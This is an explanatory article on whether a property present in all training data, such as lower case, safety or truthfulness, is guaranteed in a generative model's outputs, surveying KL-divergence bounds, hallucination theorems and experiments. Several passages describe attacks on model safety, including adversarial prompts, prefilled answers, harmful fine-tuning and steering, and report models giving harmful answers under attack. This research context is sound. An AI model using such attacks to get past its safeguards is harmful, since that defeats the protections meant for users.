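# Can a property present in all training data be guaranteed in a model's outputs?

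## What would it mean to guarantee a property of the training data in the outputs?

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new items of the same kind, such as text or images. Developers choose the examples, which gives them some control over what the model learns. They can, for instance, make a property universal in the training data, so that every document is in lower case, carries a certain mark, or lacks instructions for causing harm. Whether the model's outputs will also have that property is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

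A feature can be constant in the training data and still vary in a model's outputs. *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of image generators trained on sets in which every picture had the same number of objects while color and position varied. After training on pictures of exactly six dots, a model produced pictures with four to nine. The datasets held between 100,000 and a million images, so a shortage of examples does not explain the error. These generators were of older types than today's language models, and the result does not establish how often current systems would fail in this way.

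### From training text to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose report *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six openly released models, gave the five larger ones a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. For any stretch of text, the model computes a score for each token that might come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, as Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out:

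$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

To sample text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024), this loop repeats until the program draws a special end token.

Suppose all the training text is in lower case, and the model has only three tokens to choose from, "the", "a" and "The", with scores of 5, 3 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The model is unlikely to output "The", but no finite score would bring that token's probability to zero.

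The sampling settings change the odds. Temperature divides every score before softmax, and at 0.5 the chance of "The" falls to about one in 22,000. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "the". Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, which excludes "The" when k is 2. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, treat a model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a small amount of probability spread nearly evenly over every word. They view top-k and top-p as attempts to remove that second part. None of these settings changes the model itself, so the same model's outputs can follow a rule under one setting and break it under another.

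The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine the scores. Pretraining sets most of them. Developers adjust the weights to raise the probability of each token that comes next in the corpus; formally, they minimize the sum of $-\log p$ over those tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Midtraining then continues with the same objective on more selective data, in this case about 1.9 trillion tokens that included long documents, code and records of software agents at work. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

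Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes the usual steps. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers a user's requests well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then shifts the model toward answers that score highly under a separate reward model, which approximates human preferences. Baptista and colleagues write the goal of this second step as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In this step the model learns from its own samples, which developers cannot inspect in advance as they can a corpus.

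Fine-tuning, in the general sense, is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and either the developer or a customer can do it. Steering instead changes a model's activations, the list of numbers each layer of the network produces, while the model runs, so it requires access to them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the basic form as $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is a direction associated with some behavior, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, takes little computation and leaves the weights unchanged, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The two methods are more alike than they look, though. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector at a layer is equivalent to changing that layer's bias,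 a set of weights that the layer adds to whatever passes through it.

### Four kinds of property

A property can be defined as a yes-or-no test, a function that returns 1 if a text passes and 0 if it fails. Some tests are much harder to run than others.

The easiest properties to check concern surface form. A program can confirm that a text is all lower case by looking at one character at a time. Developers could also guarantee this property through the vocabulary, regardless of what the model learns, because a model cannot output a capital letter if none of its tokens contains one. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took a milder measure of this sort, building the 32,000-token vocabulary of their model, TypewriterLM, from historical text alone to keep modern vocabulary out. This discourages anachronism but doesn't rule it out, since the model can still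 spell a modern word from fragments.

Structural properties take more work to check. Suppose every game in a corpus of chess records contains only legal moves. The same notation can describe a legal move in one position and an illegal move in another, so a checker has to replay the game up to that point. A model that produces only legal moves has to keep track of the board position, which isn't written in the text.

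Content properties, such as "contains no harmful instructions", are even harder because someone has to decide what counts as harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) settles this by definition in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of drugs and outcomes. In that world, "drug B leads to heart failure" is benign, since a patient might ask about side effects, but "heart failure can be caused by drug B" is harmful, since it tells a person who wants to cause heart failure how to do it. Both sentences state the same fact, so a corpus can pass this test and still contain everything a reader would need to write the harmful sentence.

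Some properties are dispositions, such as honesty under pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* article opens with the example of a glass vase that is fragile, though its owner hopes it never shatters. Philosophers usually describe a disposition by pairing stimulus conditions (a knock, a fall) with a characteristic manifestation (breaking). Fragility concerns what would happen in those conditions, even if they never arise.

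A document can only record what happened in conditions that arose. Suppose two witnesses each write down a hundred true statements. Nobody threatens either of them, but only one would have told the truth under threat. Their documents could be identical, so a reader couldn't tell from them which witness would have lied. Adding documents in which a speaker resists pressure helps, because these at least sample the relevant conditions. But no corpus covers every form of pressure, and a person who turns down many small bribes might still accept a large one.

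Honesty under pressure is therefore a fact about how a speaker or a model would respond across many situations, and no single text has this property. Similarly, in computer security, an analyst checking that a program does not leak a secret has to compare runs with different secrets, because one run cannot show whether the output depends on the secret. Documents can depict a disposition or give evidence of one. Calling every document in a corpus honest is a claim about the statements or characters in it, and a conclusion about the model's own conduct needs separate support.

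### Presence, absence and near misses

Training teaches a model to produce what is present in the data more directly than it teaches the model to avoid what is absent, even though any property can logically be stated either way ("all lower case" is the same test as "no capitals"). If a mark follows every passage, the model practices predicting the mark on every passage. Something that never appears provides no tokens to practice on, so training lowers its probability only as a side effect of raising the probability of other things. The corpus also contains no examples of a writer reaching a point where the forbidden sentence would come next and choosing not to write it.

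An absence is also hard to verify, because one has to search the whole corpus for exceptions. In practice, many absences are near-universal, meaning they hold for all but a small share of the text. "Vintage" language models, trained only on text from before a chosen date, make good test cases because violations are easy to recognize. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English, filtered for anachronisms. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger one has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the corpus through misdated documents or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

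Luo and colleagues put 1,744 questions about historical events to several vintage models, including talkie and their own TypewriterLM. At most 0.1% of the events after a model's cutoff leaked under a strict standard, which required the right year and further correct detail, and at most 0.9% leaked under a relaxed standard that didn't require the year. They traced two leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running serials that had passed the filter because they were dated to the start of the series. These percentages probably make the filtering look a little more effective than it is, because a model that recalls little will also leak little. On events *before* the cutoff, which the models ought to know, TypewriterLM met the strict standard for 6.2% at best and talkie for 34.5%.

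Later stages of training can introduce properties that the first stage's data lacked. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern AI model, to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles afterward. A property is present in all training data only if the data from every stage has it.

### Four claims of rising strength

"The outputs have the property" could mean any of the following.

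1. The property holds in most free samples, that is, in ordinary use.
2. It holds for every prompt, including prompts that someone wrote in order to break it.
3. It still holds when someone alters the activations or the decoding.
4. It still holds after someone changes the weights.

The first claim is about a rate, which sampling can measure with limited precision. If 300 samples contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be close to 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At a 1% rate, a service that gives ten million answers a day would produce 100,000 failures a day.

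The second claim covers all prompts, where "prompt" means any text before the next token. This includes the opening words of the model's own answer, which an attacker can sometimes write, a technique called prefilling. One counterexample refutes the claim, but no test can try every prompt. Support therefore has to come from a proof or from a mechanism such as constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break a stated rule. With constrained decoding, the second claim can hold while the third fails, because someone can switch the constraint off.

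Claims three and four only make sense with limits. A large enough vector added at the last layer can make almost any token the most likely, and enough training on contrary data would presumably undo almost any habit. A guarantee therefore needs a stated range, such as steering up to a given strength or a given number of steps of benign fine-tuning (training on data with nothing harmful in it). Within that range, every output must have the property. A very high success rate may be useful, but it is weaker than a guarantee.

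Li and colleagues rank attacks on a model's safety in a similar order: plain harmful requests, then manipulated prompts and prefilled answers, then fine-tuning. They leave out steering because they assume the attacker cannot access the model's internals. If researchers fine-tune a model and then ask it only plain questions, their results support the fourth claim only for plain questions and don't show how the model would respond to a hostile prompt. A 99% success rate in ordinary use is good evidence for the first claim but almost none for the second.

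### A check after every passage, and a corpus with no harmful text

Two training sets from the same work illustrate these distinctions. For the first, Li and colleagues split web documents into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each passage either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category of harm. They inserted this short label, called a safety reflection, directly after the passage. The reflection is a present feature, and it is universal by construction because a program adds one after every passage.

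However, at least three properties are involved. The first is that a reflection follows every passage, which is a structural property that a text search can confirm. The second is that every reflection is *correct*, which depends on the classifier and so is near-universal at best. The third is the disposition the researchers wanted in the model, to stop when its own text turns harmful. The corpus can only depict this disposition, which it does by placing an end token after each "Unsafe" verdict. The resulting models withstood several attacks better than the comparison models did, though less well once the attacker controlled both the fine-tuning and the way the model ran.

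The property of the other training set is that it contains no harmful text. Data filtering, the removal of unwanted documents or tokens before training, aims for this property. With web text, only nearly all of the filtered data has it, because classifiers miss things and people disagree about what is harmful. MedSafetyWorld uses an exact definition of harm, so the researchers could delete every harmful sentence and know that none remained. A model trained on the rest still gave harmful answers under attack.

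## What does the mathematics of training promise?

Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of its training text. If the fit is close enough, most of the text the model generates freely must have any property shared by all text in that distribution. The usual measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and its value limits how many samples can lack the property.

Let *P* be the distribution that the training documents come from, and *Q* the model's distribution. To find the KL divergence, draw a document from *P*, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under *P* than under *Q*, and average over many draws:

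$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that training a model to maximize the likelihood of its corpus is equivalent to minimizing this divergence. The model's average loss on fresh text is the divergence plus the entropy of *P*, the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot reduce.

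### A limit on violations in free samples

Suppose a property *A* has probability 1 under *P*, so that documents without it never occur. Then the probability that a sample from the model has the property satisfies

$$Q(A)\ \ge\ e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

The proof is short. Let *S* be the set of documents that *P* can produce. They all have the property, so *Q*(*A*) is at least *Q*(*S*). One can rewrite *Q*(*S*) as an average over *P* of the ratio *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), which is the exponential of −log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)). By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average:

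$$Q(A)\ \ge\ \sum_{x\in S}Q(x)\ =\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[e^{-\log\left(P(x)/Q(x)\right)}\right]\ \ge\ e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

At a divergence of 0.01 nats per document, at least 99% of samples have the property. The divergence alone can't guarantee a higher percentage, because a model that copies *P* perfectly 99% of the time and produces samples without the property the other 1% has a divergence of almost exactly 0.01.

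Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, study the case where every training example is valid and the learner minimizes the same logarithmic loss that language models use. They observe that the standard argument, which uses Pinsker's inequality, overstates how hard validity is to achieve. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the inequality allows up to 7% of outputs to be invalid, because it covers every way in which two distributions can differ. Invalid outputs are a special case because *P* gives them zero probability.

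They use this fact to work out how many examples a learner needs. If the learner picks the best-fitting distribution from a finite list that includes *P* itself, the number of examples needed for a violation rate of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, not 1/ε². No learner that must choose from the list can improve on this growth rate. With 1/(8ε) examples or fewer, any such learner has, in some case, at least a one-in-four chance of exceeding ε. For a rate of one violation in a million documents, that means at least 125,000 examples.

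The bound rests on assumptions that real training meets only in part. The property must have probability 1 in the source of the documents, and a sample can't establish this even if every document in it has the property. A near-universal property gets a weaker bound. If one document in a thousand from the source lacks the property, a divergence of 0.01 allows about 1.4% of outputs to lack it. The divergence must also be measured between the model and the source, not between the model and its training documents, which it might have memorized.

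Nobody knows the entropy of human text, so developers can't calculate a model's divergence from its loss. But they can sometimes tell that the divergence is large. If a second model has a lower loss on the same fresh text, the first model's divergence is at least the difference between the two losses.

### Small errors in long texts

The divergence for a document is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An excess loss of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then allows up to 63% of documents to break the rule. If one model's loss is 0.01 nats per token worse than another's, its divergence over 1,000 tokens is at least 10 nats, and the guaranteed share of documents that follow the rule falls below 1 in 20,000.

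These figures are upper bounds, and actual rates are probably much lower. Much of a model's excess loss may come from mispredicting things unrelated to the rule, such as how often "large" appears where "big" would also fit. Only measurement can show how much comes from violations.

The failure rate at each step also determines how often a whole text is free of violations. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being right, given that every earlier step was right, a 1,000-step text has about a 90% chance of being clean (0.9999^1,000), and a 10,000-step text has a 37% chance. Keeping 99% of 1,000-step texts clean requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per step. The calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, because each step's rate is conditional on the steps before it.

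A program that produced whole documents at once would break the rule just as often as one that generates text one token at a time, if both sampled from the same distribution. Kalai and Vempala point out that any distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-token distributions.

### Rare prompts and prompts outside the data

A prompt fixes the opening of a text, and the model samples the rest. The divergence for whole documents splits into a part for the openings and a weighted average of the divergences for what follows each opening. Each opening's weight is its probability *P*(*x*). Since no part can be negative, no single opening can contribute more than the total:

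$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}{P(x)}$$

For a model with a total divergence of 0.01 nats per document, this gives the following limits.

| Share of documents that open with the prompt | Largest possible divergence after it | Violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All (no prompt) | 0.01 nats | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 nats | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 nat | 63% |
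| 1 in 1,000 | 10 nats | 99.995% |
| None | No limit | 100% |

Most questions people type are far rarer than one document in a thousand, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about the output for any one of them. It guarantees nothing for a prompt outside the data, because *P* doesn't define what should come next. Two models could fit the training distribution equally well but generalize differently, and so respond to such a prompt in opposite ways.

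The assurance still holds on average. If someone draws prompts from the training distribution, the overall violation rate is still at most 1%, so at most 2% of those prompts can have a violation rate of 50% or higher. An attacker, however, deliberately picks prompts that produce violations. The bound therefore supports a claim about ordinary use, provided ordinary use resembles the training text, but not about every prompt. It also doesn't cover a prefilled answer whose opening words already break the rule, since no training document starts that way.

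Some prompts have no valid continuation. Kalai and Vempala's example is a text that begins by announcing the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami, who don't exist. Unless the model retracts the premise, anything it adds will be false, and it is unlikely to retract if its training documents contain no such retractions.

### Why every token stays possible

Softmax never turns a finite score into a zero probability, so ruling out a token completely would require a score of minus infinity. Training lowers the scores of forbidden tokens, but more and more slowly as those tokens become rare. This is because, at each position, the gradient (the direction of adjustment) lowers the score of a token that didn't come next in proportion to that token's current probability. Computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic this requires a gap of about 100 between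 scores.

The training objective also penalizes a model far more for ruling out valid text than for occasionally producing text that breaks the rule. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, point out that KL(*P*‖*Q*) is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any text that *P* can produce. Moving 1% of the model's probability to texts that break the rule raises the divergence by only about 0.01 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(*Q*‖*P*), would be infinite if the model gave any probability to invalid text, but calculating it requires knowing how probable the model's own outputs are under *P*, which a corpus of examples doesn't supply.

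If a model gives every possible text some probability, it will sometimes break any rule that a text can break. As Kalai and Vempala say, what matters is how often it does.

Truncated sampling, such as top-k or top-p, sets some probabilities to exactly zero. Suppose a forbidden token has a 0.01% chance at each of 1,000 steps and never ranks among the tokens the sampler keeps. Truncation then cuts the share of texts with a violation from 9.5% to zero. But it selects tokens by rank or probability, not by whether they obey the rule, as constrained decoding does. If a prompt makes the forbidden token likely enough, the sampler will keep it.

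Truncation also removes valid tokens. The truncated model gives zero probability to some texts that *P* can produce, so its divergence is infinite and the KL bound no longer guarantees anything, even if the model breaks the rule less often than before truncation.

### True training data, false outputs

The bound shows that a close fit makes violations rare. For some properties, though, no learner can achieve a close fit from the examples it has. Kalai and Vempala proved this for truth, in an idealized setting where every training document is true.

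They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. Their main assumptions are that

- the training documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution, each with at most one such fact;
- false statements of this kind far outnumber true ones;
- nothing in the data makes one unseen statement likelier than another (a condition they later relax);
- the model is calibrated, meaning that statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

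The argument uses a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the sample is close to the probability that the next fact will be new. If half the lunch posts in a corpus report one-off facts, then about half of future lunch posts will report facts that are not in the corpus. A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for lunches it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of them are real, and since nearly all the possible ones are false, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over training sets of size *n*,

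$$\text{false rate}\ \ge\ \text{share of one-off facts}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, half of them facts that appear only once, and the third term is negligible, then at least 49% of the model's statements are false. The KL bound implies that such a model must be at least 0.67 nats per document away from *P*. The two results are consistent because calibration is a much weaker condition than a close fit.

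The theorem doesn't apply to facts that follow from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong. It also doesn't apply to facts that the corpus repeats, so it can't explain why models invent references to well-known articles.

### Generating valid text and recognizing it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to any property that splits plausible texts into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. They compare generation with an easier-sounding task, which is to say whether a given text is valid. The test set is half valid texts drawn from *P* and half errors drawn uniformly from *E*. The model acts as the classifier: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If *m* is the share of the test set that this classifier gets wrong, then

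$$\text{error rate in generation}\ \ge\ 2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here δ is a measure of miscalibration: the difference between *P* and *Q* in the total probability of texts above the threshold.

To see why this holds, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of all errors and wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of the valid texts drawn from *P*. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together these errors make up at least *f* of its output. The model also gives a total probability of at least *r* − δ to texts below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so at least *r* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*| is error. Adding the two amounts gives a total error of at least *f* + *r* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ, where *f* + *r* equals 2*m* because the test set is half valid and half invalid.

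A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time and δ is 1%, the model generates errors at least 8.4% of the time.

We can reasonably assume that δ is small for a pretrained model. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss, so training would tend to make that change. Post-training has a different objective, and Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. We can therefore infer little about a finished assistant from the lower bound.

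Besides arbitrary facts, classification errors can come from a model that can't represent the rule. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" equally often, choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them and must be wrong at least half the time, even if the pronouns match in every training sentence.

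This case matters more than birthdays for structural properties such as the legality of chess moves, where the model has to track something the text doesn't state. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The step-by-step reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes one-off details, which make errors unavoidable, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which don't. Lower case is clearly a recurring regularity, which removes one reason to expect violations but doesn't guarantee that there will be none.

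### Valid output without assumptions about probability

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked what is possible without assuming anything about the distribution of the examples. In their model, a "language" is any infinite set of texts, so it can be the set of texts with a certain property. The learner has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages and can check whether a given text belongs to a given candidate. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, *K*, and reveals its texts one by one, in any order, as long as every text in *K* eventually appears. After each example, the learner outputs a new text, but it never finds out whether that text belongs to *K*.

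They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list. After some finite number of steps, everything it outputs belongs to *K*.

Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that a learner can't, in general, identify which candidate *K* is. A simplified version of one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples shows how this differs from generating a valid output. Suppose the candidates are "all integers" and, for each *n*, "all integers from −*n* up". After any finite number of examples, *K* could be "all integers" or a set that starts at the smallest integer seen so far, so an adversary can keep the learner changing its guess forever. But the learner can always generate a valid new integer by picking one larger than any it has seen.

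*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the general algorithm, which is similarly cautious. The algorithm keeps the candidate languages that fit the examples, arranges some of them in a chain in which each language lies inside the one before, and outputs a text from the innermost language reached so far. Eventually *K* joins the chain, and because every language after it is a subset of *K*, the outputs are valid from then on.

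The theorem has limited practical use, although it looks like the guarantee that the KL bound couldn't give. The number of steps, though finite, can be arbitrarily large, and the learner can't tell when it has made its last error. If the list of candidates is finite, a number of examples fixed in advance always suffices. For infinite lists, even simple ones, *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) cites a result that the number needed may exceed any computable bound. The theorem also doesn't describe how language models learn. Its algorithm checks each text against explicit candidates, whereas a softmax model always leaves some probability on texts outside *K*.

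Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved a version in which the adversary sets a prompt at each step. But no learner can validly complete a prompt if no text in *K* begins with it.

### The price in breadth

The algorithm becomes valid by being cautious, and it may end up producing only a small part of *K*. Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a learner could eventually be able to produce every unseen text in *K* and nothing else. They assumed random examples from a distribution that covers all of *K*. No generator that works token by token can do this if identification is impossible for the list of candidates.

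With integers, for example, a generator with full breadth has to include numbers below the smallest one seen if *K* is "all integers", and exclude them if *K* starts at that number. Anyone who could check which numbers the generator can produce would therefore learn which candidate *K* is, but learning this is impossible in general. The same paper shows that negative examples (texts labeled as outside *K*) remove the obstacle for every countable list of candidates.

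Later work measures partial breadth by ranking the texts of *K* and calculating what share of the ranking a learner covers. A learner can always cover half while eventually generating only valid texts. No learner can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other half before the learner generates it. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that coverage can still be very uneven, because in the worst case valid generation forces large gaps in particular regions of the language.

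In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) place texts at points on a line or in a space, as language models do with vectors, and require coverage in every sufficiently large region. On a line, the best achievable coverage can be any value from zero to one half, depending on the candidates, and one learner can reach the best value for every possible *K*. In two or more dimensions, a learner that achieves the best coverage for one *K* may have to settle for less than the best coverage for another. A language model would fail in a comparable way if it always obeyed a rule but almost never wrote about certain topics.

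In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) set a deadline for producing each text, with earlier deadlines for more plausible texts. For some lists of candidate languages, a learner that eventually stops making errors can't be guaranteed to produce any fixed share of the language on time, however generous the deadlines. If errors may continue at a rate that shrinks to zero, a learner can produce half of the language on time, provided the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to a text's plausibility rank.

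*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies uncountable collections, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem doesn't cover. For some of these, a learner can bring its error rate to zero in the limit but can never stop making errors entirely. For others, the lowest achievable rate is some positive number, and Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for every such number. In the worst collection, an adversary can prevent any given learner from producing even one valid text. On some tasks, then, a learner's failure rate can approach zero even though no amount of testing could guarantee that it won't fail.

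### Bad examples and harmful texts

The discussion so far has assumed that every example is valid. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) studies properties that hold for nearly all examples. It separately considers a finite number of bad examples, a share of bad examples that shrinks to zero, and a constant share. If the adversary can insert infinitely many bad examples without restriction, generation becomes impossible in general, so their rate must be limited.

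Anastasopoulos and colleagues ask the learner to avoid a harmful language *H* as well. The learner sees labeled examples from *K* and from *H*, which may overlap, and must eventually output only new texts that are in *K* but not in *H*. This is at least as hard as identifying a language, so it is impossible in general. One difficulty is that the learner can never be sure a text from *K* is safe, because the adversary may later reveal that it also belongs to *H*.

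That does not conflict with the finding that negative examples help, because Kalavasis and colleagues assume negative examples from everything outside the target, while *H* leaves unlabeled some texts that are neither safe outputs nor known to be harmful.

Removing every harmful text before training would avoid the problem. The safe texts would then be the target language, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem would apply, as long as infinitely many safe texts remained and their set was on the list. But no filter for web text is exact enough to do this.

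### Whether a model can escape by abstaining

A model that always answers "I don't know" never produces a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues describe a less extreme system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are pretrained models that haven't yet been post-trained.

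Kalai and colleagues' bound still applies if "I don't know" is added to the training data, because the bound already counts it as a valid answer. A calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does, and it still has to guess when it answers questions about one-off facts. To abstain more, it must become less calibrated, which post-training can achieve. But post-training may also encourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model scores better on them by guessing. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction would be nine points.

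Abstaining helps less in the other theorems. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner must produce a new text at every step, so it can't abstain, and it doesn't need to. Where the goal is breadth, abstaining sacrifices it. Anastasopoulos and colleagues provide a special symbol for abstaining, but it counts as correct only when the supply of safe texts is finite. Their impossibility result holds even with the symbol, because a learner that always uses it fails when the supply is infinite.

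*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (2018) uses such a dummy symbol as an output that is certain to be valid. Its learner can also check whether particular texts are valid, as a developer might by asking a human reviewer. According to Rittler and Chaudhuri's summary, the number of checks can grow exponentially as the tolerated excess loss shrinks if the learner must choose from a given list of models, but only polynomially if it may build its own.

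*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines what a system gives up by abstaining. It treats the choice between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers on a large set of questions as a problem in computability theory. The problem is whether any program can separate the questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no. For some pairs of sets, no program can, however much data or computing power it has.

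To abstain reliably, a system must also recognize when it should. In the system with the database and the calculator, a fixed program makes that decision correctly for every input. A language model makes it with the same learned probabilities it uses for everything else. On a prompt unlike its training text, the KL bound therefore limits failures to abstain no better than it limits other violations.

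## How often do models break a rule that every training example obeyed?

The KL bound limits violations only as far as a model fits its data, and nobody can calculate that fit for human text. Researchers have instead built datasets in which every example follows a rule, trained models on them and counted how often the outputs break it. The failure rate ranged from one output in 10,000 to nearly every output, depending on the rule and the model.

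### Constant features in generated images

The image generators of Zhao and colleagues that turned six dots into four to nine made similar errors with other numbers. After training on pictures of three objects, they typically drew two to five. The outputs centered on the correct number but leaned slightly toward too many. The researchers tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a second network that judges whether an image is real, and variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images and rebuild them. These two kinds of model are quite different and both made this error, so the cause probably isn't a fault in one training method.

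Zhao and colleagues call the spread an "impulse response", a term from signal processing for a filter's output when its input is a single sharp spike. Here the spike is a dataset in which every image has six dots, and the response is the model's spread from four to nine. If the analogy holds, training on data with several values should produce the average of the responses to each value alone.

One experiment used images of discs colored partly red, like pie charts. When every training disc had the same proportion of red, the model produced a bell curve of proportions centered on that value. When the training discs were either 30% or 90% red, the outputs formed two separate bell curves, as predicted. When the discs were either 30% or 40% red, the outputs formed a single curve, narrower than predicted, that peaked at 35%, a proportion no training disc had. The most common outputs therefore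 broke a rule that every training disc obeyed.

When a disc's size or position was constant in the training data, the outputs stayed close to that value, but they varied more when the constant feature was the proportion of red. More varied data also made these models more likely to produce something the data never contained. For example, a training set might contain red cubes, red spheres and yellow spheres but no yellow cubes. In tests of this sort, the models kept to the combinations they had seen when there were about 20 of them, and generated new ones when there were about 80.

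### Loose and exact rules in diffusion models

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then make a new image by starting from pure noise. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, created four sets of simple pictures. Every picture in a set obeyed both a loose rule and an exact rule. In one set, the sun and a pole's shadow were on opposite sides of the pole (the loose rule), and a straight line ran from the sun through the top of the pole to the tip of the shadow (the exact rule). In another, two touching circles differed in size (the loose rule), and the larger radius was √2 times the smaller (the exact rule).

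The researchers generated 2,000 images for each of the four sets and found only one violation of a loose rule in total. The models followed the exact rules much less closely. The measured lengths scattered widely, and even their average trend missed the correct ratio. The models did worse on the circles than on the shadows. The conclusion was the same with larger training sets (up to 40,000 images, compared with 2,000 to 4,000 at first), higher resolution and newer architectures.

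Han and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each violation departs from the training pictures. To put the sun and the shadow on the same side, a model would have to draw a kind of picture it had never seen, but a picture with a slightly overlong shadow looks like the training pictures in every other respect. They also trained a classifier to recognize pictures that followed the rule exactly and used it to guide generation. This helped only a little, because such pictures are so hard to distinguish from ones that nearly follow the rule.

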